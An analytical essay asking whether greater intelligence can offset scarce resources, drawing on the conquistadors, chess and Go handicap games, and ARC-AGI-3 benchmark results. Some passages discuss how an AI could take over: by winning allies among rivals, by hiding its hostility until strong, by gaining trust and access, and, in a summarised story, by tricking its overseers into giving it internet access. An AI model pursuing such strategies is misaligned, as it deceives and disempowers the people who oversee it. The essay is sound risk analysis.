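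But AlphaGo Zero also relied on accumulated knowledge. It built this up quickly by playing 4.9 million games against itself, with each version learning from the games of earlier ones. This was possible because a computer can play Go without waiting for outside events, whereas someone developing a drug or a way to survive in the Arctic has to wait to see how patients respond or how people fare through a winter. The example shows that one system can replace a civilisation's knowledge where practice is fast and cheap, but it doesn't show how far this is true elsewhere.

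Yudkowsky also pointed to a chess game in which Garry Kasparov beat thousands of people who chose their moves together online, with four chess masters to guide them. Thousands of brains are evidently not thousands of times as good as one. The game shows how much people lose when they have to combine their thoughts by talking. It doesn't show what a mind can do without a culture, because Kasparov had learned from generations of chess players.

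The two also disagreed about whether human thinking limits progress in AI. Chollet wrote that brains had never been a significant bottleneck. Yudkowsky imagined AI researchers who think 1,000 times as fast but can't do new experiments in physics or biology. He suggested that other steps might then limit the speed-up to 50 times, which would still fit a century of progress into two years. He had no data for the figure of 50, but Chollet's position requires almost no speed-up, which is much harder to believe.

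Chollet and Yudkowsky disagreed less about the pace of science than the tone of their exchange suggests. Chollet argued that scientific progress has been linear even though science builds on its own results, because each advance makes the next one harder. Yudkowsky objected that the world economy has grown exponentially, but he broadly agreed about recent science and blamed human bureaucracies for its slow progress.

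Chollet was probably right about where human power comes from, but wrong to infer a limit on machines from it. Yudkowsky thought it didn't matter whether an AI is one agent or a hundred, as long as it acts coherently towards a goal. A million copies that share their discoveries are more like a civilisation than a brain, so a limit on individual brains wouldn't apply to them. In *AI 161 Part 2*, Zvi Mowshowitz describes a common form of this mistake, in which people list things that a much smarter human couldn't do alone and conclude that superintelligent AI would differ little from today's.

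### Three conquests by small forces

Human societies have also dominated one another, sometimes starting with very little power. In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* (2020), Daniel Kokotajlo used three cases from the early 1500s to argue that an AI could take over without first being stronger than the rest of the world combined.

Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, intending to conquer an empire of several million. He entered the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan, as a guest and took the emperor hostage. When the Spanish governor sent a force twice the size of his to arrest him, Cortés defeated it and recruited the survivors. The people of the capital drove him out in 1520, killing many of his men, but he came back a year later and took the city.

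Francisco Pizarro invaded the Inca empire with 168 soldiers in 1532. He told the emperor that he came in peace, then ambushed him at their meeting and ruled through him for months. Afonso de Albuquerque set out to seize for Portugal the ports that controlled Indian Ocean trade. By 1513 he held most of them, though his attack on Aden failed.

| | Cortés | Pizarro | Afonso |
|---|---|---|---|
| European troops | About 500 at first, 1,000 at the end | 168 at first | Usually about 1,000 |
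| Weapons | Steel, horses and guns, all new to the Aztecs | Steel, horses and guns, all new to the Incas | Better ships, armour and cannon, though some enemies had more guns |
| Disease | Smallpox, from 1520 | An epidemic and a civil war were under way | No part |
| Local allies | Nearly all of the final army | Inca generals and puppet emperors | Crucial to many victories |
| Experience | Earlier Spanish conquests | Cortés's example | A century of Portuguese expansion around Africa |

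The Spanish conquest of Mexico depended on local allies. In the final assault, Cortés had 80,000 to 200,000 local warriors against 80,000 to 300,000 Aztecs, so the two armies were roughly the same size. At most about one in 80 of his soldiers was Spanish. The few hundred Spaniards won by leading enemies the empire already had.

Kokotajlo's *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors* describes conquest as a diplomatic process. The conqueror persuades people to obey him, partly by becoming the leader that each group expects the others to accept. Each victory brings new allies for the next battle, so he never has to beat everyone at once.

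Weapons clearly helped, but people disagree about how much. Spanish guns were slow to reload, and many soldiers swapped their metal armour for Aztec cloth armour, which was more comfortable and nearly as good. In *predictions questions about conquistadors*, Kokotajlo expected to rank steel armour as most important, then horses, steel weapons and guns, but gave himself only a 20% chance of getting the order right. Some critics think he underrates horses. Infantry who had never faced cavalry didn't know how to stop a charge, and small groups of riders scattered thousands of men.

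Other critics attribute the conquests mainly to disease, but disease better explains why Spanish rule lasted, since the shrinking population was less and less able to throw the Spaniards out. Smallpox killed huge numbers of people, but it reached Tenochtitlan only after Cortés had fled, and it killed his allies as well as his enemies. In Peru, disease mattered earlier, because an epidemic helped to start the civil war that Pizarro exploited. Afonso succeeded without any help from disease.

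Kokotajlo thinks the missing factor is skill in strategy and diplomacy. He doubts that 500 local warriors would have conquered Mexico if Cortés had given them all his equipment, trained them and left. But this thought experiment changes more than skill. Local warriors would have belonged to one side in old feuds, whereas the Spaniards were outsiders who could call on ships and reinforcements and claimed to speak for a distant king.

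It is hard to know how much luck was involved. Kokotajlo estimates that six to twelve other parties wandered around the Americas, found little and died of hunger or something similar, and both Cortés and Pizarro nearly met the same end. Spain could send another expedition after one failed, and only one had to succeed for the Aztec empire to fall.

There is no good evidence that the Spaniards were innately more intelligent than the Aztecs or Incas. Kokotajlo attributes their diplomatic skill to experience, since they had conquered strangers before, while the Incas had never met people from another continent. These cases show that a small group with moderate advantages can sometimes take over a much larger society. To apply them to AI, Kokotajlo has to assume that greater intelligence would bring the same benefits as experience. That is plausible for planning and judging people's motives, but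 less so for immunity to smallpox or a supply of steel.

The conquerors also depended on the organisation of the empires they attacked. Pizarro could give orders through the captive emperor because millions of people were used to obeying an emperor. The Spaniards took over the existing systems of tribute and forced labour. The Maya had no single ruler to capture, and their last independent kingdom held out until 1697.

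### Authority, trust and many copies

Patel bases his argument about AI on this kind of authority. Donald Trump is powerful, he writes, because hundreds of millions of people consider the American government legitimate and it gives him authority, not because his brain outperforms everyone else's. Board games like Go and Diplomacy mislead people about this because their designers built them to reward strategic reasoning. Patel accepts that a digital mind could have whatever skills Trump has. But companies are training AI systems for valuable work such as coding, and he thinks skill at such work has little to do with gaining power.

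Patel expects automated firms to outcompete everyone else in ordinary commercial ways, rather than one AI to outwit the world. Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine, died poor, but Patel thinks that having many people like him helped Britain build an empire. He also cites the economist Garett Jones, who argues that a country's average IQ is strongly related to its success, whereas a person's IQ is only modestly related to their income. Patel thinks this is because intelligent people also benefit those around them, since they save and cooperate more.

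The weakest part of Jones's argument is that IQ correlates more strongly with income across countries than across individuals. Averages correlate more strongly than individual results even when no one's ability benefits anyone else. If income depended slightly on ability and mostly on luck, the luck would cancel out over a million people, and a country's average income would closely follow its average ability. The size of the effect is better evidence. Jones estimates that an extra IQ point goes with about 1% more pay for an individual but about 6% more output per person for a country.

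Those estimates depend on national scores that researchers dispute. Many studies use a collection by the psychologist Richard Lynn, who relied on small, unrepresentative samples for some countries and guessed other countries' scores from those of their neighbours. In 2010, Jelte Wicherts and colleagues argued that he had left out many African samples with higher scores. Cause and effect may also run the other way, since wealth pays for schools and food, which both raise test scores.

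The cases of Cortés and Pizarro support Patel's main point even without the national scores. But the point explains who has power now better than how people get it. Stalin had no office when he joined a small illegal party. He gained authority over decades, largely by working out whom to promote and whom to turn against whom. Some of that took social intelligence, so intelligence can help a ruler gain authority even if the ruler then relies on that authority from day to day.

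A reader of Patel's essay gave a different reply, imagining thousands of nearly identical copies of a very capable AI, all pursuing the same goals. People need trust and authority to organise others because each person has their own goals and has to be paid, persuaded or threatened. The copies would need much less persuasion to act together. They could also combine a physicist's knowledge with a politician's understanding of people, whereas human societies have to bring different people together to do this.

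Copies won't always cooperate, though. Two copies of a chess program will play against each other, because each has instructions to win. Copies may also make the same mistakes. In the totem pole experiment, about five players in six contributed an invention that was new to their group, and identical players might have contributed much less. An operator could reduce this problem by giving the copies different information or training, but they would then have less in common.

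Even a well-coordinated group of machines would start without property, votes or legal rights. Grace argues that an AI's power will depend on what people allow it to do. Most of its work would go to customers and the income to its owners. A thinker twice as intelligent as anyone else wouldn't have technology twice as good, because technology comes from the whole of society. It could only buy a larger share of what is already for sale. The atomic bomb took about a hundred thousand people several years, even with von Neumann's help.

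Distrust may limit machines further. If employers can't tell what an AI system's real goals are, Grace expects them to prefer a less capable person or a simpler tool for important jobs. That preference will last only while people remain suspicious, and a system that works well for years will win trust whether or not it deserves it. Trust can be misplaced, as when the Inca emperor agreed to meet Pizarro because Pizarro had promised to come in peace.

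Some of the skills that bring power may also have little room for improvement. Grace suggests that people would soon learn to resist much better advertising, and that plans could become only slightly more complicated than today's before unpredictable events made them fail. AISafety.info compares a superintelligence to the chess champion Magnus Carlsen, who will beat you even though you can't predict his moves. It adds that this reasoning applies only where there are many possible strategies to search, but says this is true of the real world. Both may be right about different activities, since hacking a computer network offers many strategies that nobody has tried, while persuading a stranger to hand over their savings may not.

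An automated firm would avoid some of these obstacles, since a company can already own property, sign contracts and hire people. Grace points out that large organisations seek power and do things far beyond any individual, and that people mostly keep them under control. But a company's employees can refuse orders or tell the newspapers, and a firm run by copies of one AI might have nobody who would do either.

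The East India Company's shareholders in London were too far away to control Robert Clive, whom the company had sent to Bengal to protect its trade. In 1757, he defeated the ruler's much larger army at Plassey after making a secret deal with one of its commanders, and within eight years the company was collecting Bengal's taxes. Like Cortés, Clive won by finding allies among his opponent's rivals.

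How much AI there is, and whose goals it serves, may matter more than how intelligent any one system is. Grace thinks AI systems slightly more capable in total than von Neumann probably couldn't take over the world, but systems as capable as a million human civilisations probably could. Most of that capacity might be used for work people assigned, and only the rest could go towards gaining power.

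## Games in which the stronger player starts with less

Games allow a kind of comparison that history doesn't, since nobody can rerun the conquest of Mexico with fewer horses or a less skilful Cortés. In an odds game, the stronger player starts with some pieces missing, and people can play hundreds of games while changing only the pieces, the opponents or the time limit. If the two sides score equally, the missing pieces have offset the difference in skill. Odds games therefore show how large an advantage in resources makes up for a given difference in skill, though only for that game.

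Chess players measure skill with Elo ratings. A win counts as one point and a draw as half, and a player's expected score per game is:

Expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(D/400))

D is the opponent's rating minus the player's own. In *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess*, the blogger titotal, rated about 1,100, plays Stockfish 14, rated about 3,549, so D is 2,449. Dividing by 400 gives about 6.12, and 10^6.12 is about 1.3 million, so without a handicap titotal should score about one point in 1.3 million games. A handicap that raises that score to half a point per game cancels Stockfish's 2,449-point lead.

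### An amateur against Stockfish

By the usual count, a pawn is worth 1 point, a knight or bishop 3, a rook 5 and a queen 9. Each side starts with 39 points, not counting the king. titotal tried four handicaps:

| Stockfish started without | Material, titotal against Stockfish | titotal's wins |
|---|---|---|
| A queen | 39 to 30 | 9 of 10 games |
| Two bishops | 39 to 33 | About half |
| A rook | 39 to 34 | About 2% |
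| A knight | 39 to 36 | None |

With an extra queen, titotal beat Stockfish by avoiding risks and trading pieces whenever possible. Titotal started with 39 points of material to Stockfish's 30, a lead of 30%. Trading off all the knights and bishops would make it 27 to 18, a lead of 50%, and leave Stockfish fewer pieces for setting traps.

Rook odds were much harder than two-bishop odds, although the two handicaps differ by only one point. The extra rook starts in a corner and usually does little until late in the game. Until then, titotal was in effect playing Stockfish on equal terms, and had usually lost most of the advantage before the rook could help. titotal needed about 20 games to get a draw and another 30 to get a win. The two-bishop result is less certain, because titotal describes only four of those games, two won and two lost.

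titotal was answering Robert Miles, who had compared people fighting a superhuman AI to an amateur playing a grandmaster. titotal's reply was that an amateur with an extra queen can win, and that some shortages of resources are too great for any intelligence to overcome. This is certainly true in chess, where a player with only a king can't win. But the experiment was a poor guide to how great the shortage has to be, because Stockfish's developers didn't design it for games in which it starts far behind.

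### Programs trained to start behind

Leela Chess Zero is an open-source program about as strong as Stockfish in ordinary chess. In March 2024, it played the grandmaster David Navara without one of its knights and lost 3–7, according to VnExpress' *Siêu máy chấp mã, thua Đại kiện tướng cờ vua*. Volunteers then trained versions of Leela for odds games, using training games at knight odds against a program that imitated strong human players (Marcogio9, 2024, *Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games*).

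The new version played 18 games at knight odds against the grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman, winning 14, drawing 2 and losing 2. An older program, Komodo, had won 3, drawn 8 and lost 10 in its matches against grandmasters. The table shows some later results.

| Date | Leela's handicap | Opponent | Opponent's time | Leela's result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Knight | Joel Benjamin | 60 minutes, plus 30 seconds a move | Lost 3.5–4.5 |
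| May 2025 | Knight | Hikaru Nakamura | 3 minutes, plus 2 seconds a move | Won 14–2 |
| Mid-2025 | Rook | Hikaru Nakamura | 3 minutes, plus 2 seconds a move | Won 9.5–4.5 |
| November 2025 | Rook | 17 players in Jerusalem | 90 minutes, plus 30 seconds a move | Won 22–9 |
| March 2026 | Queen for a knight | Jeffery Xiong | 3 minutes, plus 1 second a move | Lost 14–20 |

Nakamura is one of the world's best players of blitz, in which each player has only a few minutes for the whole game. He won one of his 16 games at knight odds, drew two and lost 13. Other players in the world top 50 had done worse. Larry Kaufman, the grandmaster who tunes the odds programs and runs them on his home computers, reports in *Finally, Hikaru vs LeelaKnightOdds match!* (Kaufman, 2025) that they had scored 4% in 80 games, without a win.

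*Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* (Kaufman, 2025) reports that Nakamura was surprised to lose again even when the chess engine Leela started without a rook. Leela won seven games, Nakamura won two, and five were drawn. Nakamura had also drawn a match in which Leela started without its queen, but that was in bullet chess, where players usually get about a minute each for the whole game.

The Jerusalem event gave people much more time. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* reports that Leela won 18 of the 31 games at rook odds, drew 8 and lost 5, although it played at blitz speed and handled up to 12 games at once. It scored 71% of the points against opponents rated 2,166 on average. Under the Elo formula, that score implies a rating about 155 points above the opposition's, so Leela performed at 2,321 without a rook. Players normally need 2,300 for the title of FIDE Master,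 two steps below grandmaster. Many of the opponents were teenagers, whose ratings often lag behind their real strength, so 2,321 may be too low.

In Jerusalem, everyone who beat Leela at rook odds did so with an accuracy of at least 97%, as measured by the chess site Lichess using Stockfish. Some players lost with accuracies of 90% to 92%. The winners' scores are high partly because Lichess calculates accuracy from how much each move reduces the player's chance of winning, so anyone who keeps an extra rook safe to the end will score highly. Still, the losing scores show how few mistakes it took to lose a rook's advantage.

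In the queen-for-knight challenge, Leela played without its queen and its opponent without one knight, which put the human six points ahead in material. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) describes a $300 prize for the first titled player to come out ahead over 30 consecutive games. At three minutes a game, Leela scored over 86% in the first 300 games against strong players, so Kaufman allowed an extra second per move. Several grandmasters still failed. Xiong, whose blitz rating is above 2,700, won the prize after a losing first day. The next best score was 25–32.

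Prize matches are better evidence than the million or so casual games people have played against these programs online. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds*, an analysis of casual games, suggests that win rates in these games overstate Leela's strength. People who start winning tend to stop or choose a harder handicap, while those who keep losing stay interested. Many also copy Leela's fast pace, which makes them play worse.

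### Playing for mistakes

A conventional chess program looks for the move that works best if the opponent replies perfectly. This makes sense when the game is even. But in a lost position, every move loses against perfect replies, so the program has no good way to choose the move most likely to cause a mistake.

In *GM Awonder Liang vs Leela Knight Odds Rapid match*, Kaufman (2024) discusses a choice between two losing moves. One gives up a rook, which is much like resigning. The other lets the opponent force checkmate, but only by finding a brilliant sacrifice that even a grandmaster could miss. If the opponent found it six times in ten, the game would continue the other four times, although a program that calculates with perfect replies would rate the move as losing to a quick checkmate.

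Searching further ahead can even make such a program worse at odds chess. Joshi (2025), in *Search-contempt*, tested two search methods for Leela at queen odds against the same opponent:

| Positions searched per move | Wins with ordinary search | Wins with Joshi's method |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23% | 37% |
| 800 | 35% | 58% |
| 20,000 | 25% | 82% |

With ordinary search, Leela at first found better traps as it searched further. Beyond a certain point, it also found the opponent's best reply to each trap and stopped setting them. Joshi's method limits how well the opponent plays in the program's search. After examining the opponent's possible replies a set number of times, the program fixes its estimate of how likely each one is, including the mistakes. It then spends the rest of its search improving its own moves. This raised its rating against people online by about 150 Elo points.

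More search lowered Leela's results when it relied on a false model of the opponent, and raised them once the model was more realistic. In these games, predicting people better helped Leela more than playing better chess in the ordinary sense.

The odds programs also avoid trades, which is the opposite of titotal's strategy. Kaufman points out that being behind by 9 to 8 is better than being behind by 5 to 4, because the opponent has 12.5% more material rather than 25% more. Keeping pieces on the board also keeps the position complicated. Most of Leela's wins in Jerusalem came from complications that a master could usually work out with enough time, but sooner or later the players missed something. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* compares the experience to playing while tired.

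These programs greatly changed how much material a skill advantage can offset. titotal, who is rated about 1,100, won nine games in ten against Stockfish when it played without its queen. *Queen for Knight challenge* (Kaufman, 2026) says that players below FIDE Master level generally can't win a blitz match against Leela with the same advantage. Part of the difference comes from the speed of blitz, but Stockfish's results still underestimated the limit of what skill can do without a queen by many hundreds of rating points.

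Results from the normal starting position wouldn't have shown this. According to Hindustan Times' *Black is OK. White has a problem* (2026), most games between top programs end in draws, and perfect play by both sides probably leads to a draw too. A player that almost never loses from an even start has little left to gain there, but it may still have a lot of room to improve from a bad position, and there is no sign yet of a ceiling on odds play. Kaufman comments in *Does Leela Odds bots know to play in a different way* that the programs ignore the clock and who they are playing. They could improve by taking these into account, or by studying an opponent's past games for likely mistakes.

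### What a head start is worth

An extra piece helps a strong player more than a weak one. titotal quotes Kaufman's estimates of the rating gap that a knight cancels, which he made from experience of games between people:

| Stronger player's rating | Weaker player who could draw level with an extra knight | Gap cancelled |
|---|---|---|
| 2,400 | 1,800 | 600 points |
| 1,800 | 1,400 | 400 points |
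| 1,400 | 1,100 | 300 points |
| 1,100 | 900 | 200 points |

Kaufman estimates that a knight is worth about 1,000 rating points when the weaker player is an international master, the title just below grandmaster, but about 50 when the weaker player is an average eight-year-old. Weak players lose pieces by accident so often that one extra piece rarely decides the game. As a child, titotal often lost to a parent who had started without a queen.

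The value of material therefore depends on the skill of whoever uses it. An army with twice the equipment gains little if nobody knows how to use it. Similarly, people might have far more resources than an AI system but fail to use them well, especially against methods they had never seen.

Time to think also raises the value of an extra piece. In blitz at rook odds, Leela had a performance rating of 2,909 against players from the world top 50. Against the players in Jerusalem, who had more time, its performance rating was 2,321. Leela played quickly in both cases, so most of the roughly 600-point difference came from the time its opponents had. Kaufman estimates that in slow games, a player rated 2,400 would draw even with Leela at rook odds, and a player rated 2,600 would do so at knight odds. Nakamura, who is rated well above 2,600, lost heavily at knight odds in games of a few minutes.

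In the discussion of the queen-for-knight challenge, Christopher Whittington, a chess programmer since 1980, objected that blitz proves nothing because people make blind errors at that speed. He is right that the results don't show how much a queen is worth in slow chess. But many real contests also have deadlines, which would favor a machine that thinks faster than people.

Benjamin had an hour for each game and won his first two by steering towards closed positions with matching rows of pawns, which chess programs have long handled badly. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn’t need to be)* gives a more extreme example, a blocked position in which White has extra pieces that can't achieve anything. A person can see at once that the game is a draw, but Stockfish evaluates it as winning for White. Yet Stockfish's rating is more than 800 points above the highest any human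 has reached, which gives it an expected score of about 99% against a player with that rating. A player can have weaknesses that a beginner would notice and still beat everyone, unless the opponent has enough material and time to reach positions that expose them.

Leela does lose when its handicap is large enough. One reader of *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds*, who had played perhaps 15 ordinary games of chess, played against Leela without its bishops and knights, and won after several losses and a stalemate. Once Leela had also lost a rook, the reader could consider every threat Leela could make. Skill at finding good moves helps less when there are few moves to choose from. Restricting what an AI system can do may therefore reduce the value of its intelligence more than giving its opponents extra resources would.

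### How far Go players thought they were from perfection

In Go, two players take turns placing stones to surround territory, and a weaker player can start with extra stones on the board. Long before programs could beat them, Go players used these handicaps to estimate how far they were from perfect play. *Statistical measures of ideal pro strength* (Myers, 2005), a forum post, relays a quotation from Bruce Wilcox's book *EZ-GO* on the subject. Most estimates put God, meaning a perfect player, three ranks above the top professionals, or about three stones on the amateur scale. One professional reportedly said he wouldn't bet his life on a game against God without a four-stone handicap.

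These were guesses by the strongest human players about the limits of perfect play. Programs have since surpassed those players, and the handicap needed to make a game between them even shows the least that the players could have been short of perfect play.

Lantz writes in *go lives* that FineArt, a strong Go program, gives professionals a two-stone handicap online and wins about 90% of the games. Those are casual games at one minute a move. The first serious match of this kind took place in July 2026, when the world's top player, Shin Jin-seo, played KataGo with the same handicap. Son reports in *World No. 1 Go player Shin Jin-seo falls to KataGo* that Shin chose two stones because he thought an even game was hopeless and three stones would favour him.

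Two stones are worth about 18 points of territory. Shin resigned the first game after an unusual second move by KataGo made his month of preparation useless. In the second, he played a memorised sequence of more than 50 moves that settled a quarter of the board, which left KataGo less room to complicate the game. Korea JoongAng Daily's *‘Shin-telligence’ beats an actual AI in two-stone handicap Go match* reports that he won by 4.5 points. He won the third game by 11.5 points. Shin did better after he made the game smaller and simpler, as titotal did by trading pieces.

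The conditions favoured Shin. Yangcheng Evening News' *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026) reports that he had five hours for each game, while KataGo had 20 seconds a move and had to stop calculating during his turns. Shin said afterwards that he couldn't be confident of consistently beating KataGo with a two-stone handicap. Before the match, he had never won a practice game at that handicap against a program of similar strength, according to International Business Times' *Go World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Shocks AI KataGo With 4.5-Point Win*.

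The old estimate of three or four stones still looks reasonable. Two or three stones seems about the right handicap between Shin and current programs, and a perfect player would be at least as strong as those programs. But people have also improved. The professional Park Jung-sang, quoted in The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026), thinks even three stones would have been difficult without the ten years players have spent learning from AI. If he is right, professionals before 2016 were further from perfection than the guess of three stones implied.

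Other experts made the opposite mistake and underestimated Shin. Before the match, some analysts suggested that he might need six stones, and many thought one win in three games would be a success. The forum discussion *3 stones handicap against AI* (Sorin, 2019) mentions Shin's view that AI would never be able to give top professionals four stones. Nobody has shown him to be wrong, but the largest handicap AI could give is still unknown. When KataGo is behind, it plays much as Stockfish does, and Shin remarked that it takes no desperate risks. A program trained on human mistakes, like the Leela odds versions, could therefore perhaps give more stones.

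A gap of two or three stones is small in a game that lasts more than 200 moves, but it nearly always decides an even game. Myers understood the American Go Association's rating system to assume that a player two stones stronger wins about 97% of the time. Professionals could therefore be right that they were fairly close to perfect play and still have almost no chance against an opponent that was closer still.

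### From the board to the world

Odds games understate what intelligence could achieve elsewhere, because both players can see the whole board and know the rules, and neither can bring in pieces from outside. Leela can't hide a rook, get an opponent's knight to switch sides or invent a stronger piece, whereas Cortés recruited most of his final army after he landed. titotal accepts that secrets, defections and new technology would favour the more intelligent side in a real conflict.

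titotal's hopeful case is one in which people discover a hostile AI early, while they still have an overwhelming advantage. A reader of the essay objected that detecting deception is itself a battle of brains, and that a hostile AI would not reveal itself while it was weak. In chess, both sides know from the first move that they have an opponent. People who didn't know this could spend years giving an AI more access and more resources, and the handicap would shrink before they thought of the situation as a contest.

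Chess odds are also a smaller handicap than an AI system could face in a conflict with people. Leela without a queen still has 30 of its 39 points of material, and the rules guarantee it every other turn. An AI system might begin with no property or weapons, on computers that its opponents could switch off. titotal notes that such a system would depend on people for electricity and could face all the world's armed forces. Nobody knows how to convert that imbalance into chess pieces, so a win at rook odds doesn't show whether an AI could overcome it.

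The people who played Leela also had to play alone, and they could not win the prize if they used a chess program. Even a beginner with an extra rook would almost certainly beat Leela if Stockfish chose the beginner's moves. In a real conflict, people could pool their knowledge and use other AI systems. titotal suggests that a less intelligent AI under human control might defeat a more intelligent one if it had greater resources. For that, people would need AI systems they could rely on, and they would have to agree on what to do with them.

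People might also be satisfied with a draw. In the queen-for-knight challenge, draws were fairly easy to get because Leela usually let players repeat moves when it was still far behind. Players turned many of these draws down because only a winning score earned the prize. A government defending institutions it already controls may only need to avoid losing, but it would have to keep avoiding it, because no rule ends a real conflict when a position repeats.

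Both Xiong and Shin won only after losing and changing their approach. Xiong also credited the many games he had played earlier against Leela's queen-odds version. People facing a hostile AI could prepare with simulations and weaker systems, but a first defeat might leave them unable to try again.

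## Solving new problems with few observations and little money

Unlike a chess player, someone who wants to cure a disease or design a new weapon doesn't know all the rules at the start. They must first find out how things work, which takes observations and usually money. If greater intelligence can make up for a shortage of both, an AI system that starts with almost nothing could achieve a great deal. Otherwise, the people who own the laboratories keep a large advantage.

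### Deducing physics from a falling apple

Yudkowsky's short story *That Alien Message* (2008) is the best-known argument that a superior mind would need very few observations. In the story, humans have an average IQ of 140, and one person in a thousand is a potential Einstein. One night, stars begin to flare or fade, one every second, and scientists read the changes as binary digits. The first 4.2 million digits form a picture on a grid. A second picture arrives ten years later, and physicists start working out the laws of a universe with five spatial dimensions. The third forces a major correction to their theory, but the fifth looks almost exactly as they expect.

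The senders turn out to be dim, slow creatures who are probably running our universe on a computer. Humans study the senders' psychology, persuade them to grant internet access, and trick one of them into mixing chemicals that assemble into tiny machines. This takes half a billion years for humanity but only three days for the senders, who never suspect anything.

Yudkowsky uses the story to argue that even Einstein came nowhere near making full use of his data. He claims that a superintelligence with a webcam would have thought of general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame of a falling apple, though it might still consider Newton's theory more likely. The story can't support this, because Yudkowsky decided how much physics the pictures would reveal. The humans in it also have ten years to study each picture, so it illustrates thinking for longer at least as much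 as thinking better.

titotal, who has a doctorate in computational physics, wrote a detailed reply. It accepts that a few frames reveal a lot. From two frames in which the apple has turned slightly, an AI system could infer a solid object moving in three dimensions, and a third frame could show that the apple is speeding up. But after that, each new frame of the same fall adds less.

Footage of two apples falling side by side would even seem to count against Newton, because the apples don't visibly move towards each other. If they weigh 100 grams each and are half a metre apart, their attraction moves each one about 1.3 nanometres in ten seconds. (titotal's figure is about a tenth of that because of an arithmetic slip, which doesn't affect the argument.) That is about a millionth of a pixel if one pixel covers a millimetre, and a gentle breeze pushes each apple billions of times harder than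 the other apple pulls it. To measure this kind of attraction in 1798, Henry Cavendish needed heavy lead balls, a delicate hanging balance and an enclosure that kept out air currents.

To explain the fall with Newton's theory, the AI system would have to suppose that an object about 10^25 times as heavy as the apple was out of view. It could explain the frames more simply by supposing that the ground pulls on everything, or that the camera is in an accelerating spaceship. titotal also illustrated the reply with pictures of an apple and grass, then revealed that both were computer graphics made with software that contains neither theory of gravity.

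titotal refutes a stronger claim than the one Yudkowsky made. Einstein himself started from the idea that gravity feels the same as being in an accelerating spaceship, so a superintelligence might well think of relativity early. But it would think of many other theories too, and it couldn't safely build anything that depended on relativity until it knew which of them was true.

### How much information a discovery needs

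To pick out one of N equally likely hypotheses, a thinker needs this much information:

Bits needed = log₂ N

Yudkowsky notes in *That Alien Message* that no thinker can expect one more bit of information to rule out more than half of the remaining possibilities, weighted by their probability. This sets a minimum on how much information any thinker can expect to need to solve a problem.

By this count, a few pictures look like more than enough. If the shortest program for simulating general relativity is 4,000 bits long, picking it out from all programs of that length takes 4,000 bits of information. The first picture in the story contains about a thousand times as much.

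But a bit helps only if the competing theories make different predictions about it. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating beliefs, shows why:

New odds = old odds × (probability of the observation under theory A / probability under theory B)

If both theories give the observation the same probability, the fraction equals 1 and the odds don't change. Newton's and Einstein's predictions for a falling apple differ by roughly one part in a billion, far too little for a webcam to detect. A thinker that starts with odds of 1,000 to 1 in favour of Newton will still have those odds after watching a million frames, however intelligent it is.

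Mercury's orbit shifts by about a hundredth of a degree per century more than Newton's theory predicts, and general relativity accounts for the difference. In *Einstein's Speed*, Yudkowsky imagines another Earth where scientists add one correction after another to Newton's theory until someone unifies them. People there insist that nobody could have found the final equations from Mercury's orbit alone, although Einstein managed with little more. Yudkowsky is right that the way a discovery happened can make it seem to have needed more evidence than it did. But Einstein relied on measurements of Mercury's position that generations of astronomers had made through telescopes.

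Intelligence also helps in designing tests. Suppose that one of 1,000 vials is contaminated and each test takes a week. Testing the vials one at a time would take about 500 weeks on average, or almost ten years. A better method is to number the vials in binary, which takes ten digits, and prepare ten mixtures. The first mixture gets a drop from every vial whose first digit is 1, the second from every vial whose second digit is 1, and so on. The experimenter then tests all ten mixtures at once and works out the contaminated vial's number from which ones are positive. The cleverer design cuts the search from almost ten years to a week, but it can't shorten the test itself.

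### Learning the rules of unfamiliar games

Since March 2026, researchers have had a direct way to compare how many trials people and AI systems need. The ARC Prize Foundation, which grew out of Chollet's puzzles, released a set of simple computer games called ARC-AGI-3. A player gets no instructions and has to discover both the rules and the goal by trying things. The score for each level depends on the number of actions:

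Score = (actions a person needed / actions the AI system needed)², up to a maximum of 100%

An AI system that takes twice as many actions as the person scores 25%, and one that takes ten times as many scores 1%. According to The Decoder, every leading model scored below 1% when the games came out. The formula originally compared AI systems with the second-best human player on each level. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that this target depended too much on luck, so the foundation switched to more typical human play, which is easier to match.

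OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra nearly completed the test in September, but only in OpenAI's own setup, which preserved both Astra's notes and its earlier reasoning between moves. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a score of 99.9% in that setup and 62.7% in the standard one, which is the same for every company's models and let Astra carry forward only the notes it wrote. The table compares recent models in the standard setup with their best results, taken from ARC Prize's *Results* and from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*.

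| Model | Released in 2026 | Standard setup | Best reported score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

Many people compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% scored by OpenAI's previous model. Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, points out that the 7.8% came from the standard setup, so the comparison exaggerates the improvement. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already shown how much the setup affected the older model's results. Once the model could keep its reasoning, it solved all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first.

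The higher scores are more informative for a comparison with people, though, because human players remember what they were thinking one move ago, and a model that keeps losing its train of thought has a disadvantage they don't. Memory mattered more than reasoning effort, since Astra scored 96.7% on its lowest reasoning setting in OpenAI's setup, well above its result on the highest setting in the standard one.

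In OpenAI's setup, Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to keep their lead on this measure even after AI systems learned to solve the games. As it played, Astra built compact theories of the games, recording the objects, their positions and the rules in its own shorthand, and used these notes to plan long sequences of moves. In another test, where it could write and run programs, it tackled a maze with guards by writing separate programs for navigation, combat and the guards' patrols, and checked its predictions against what happened.

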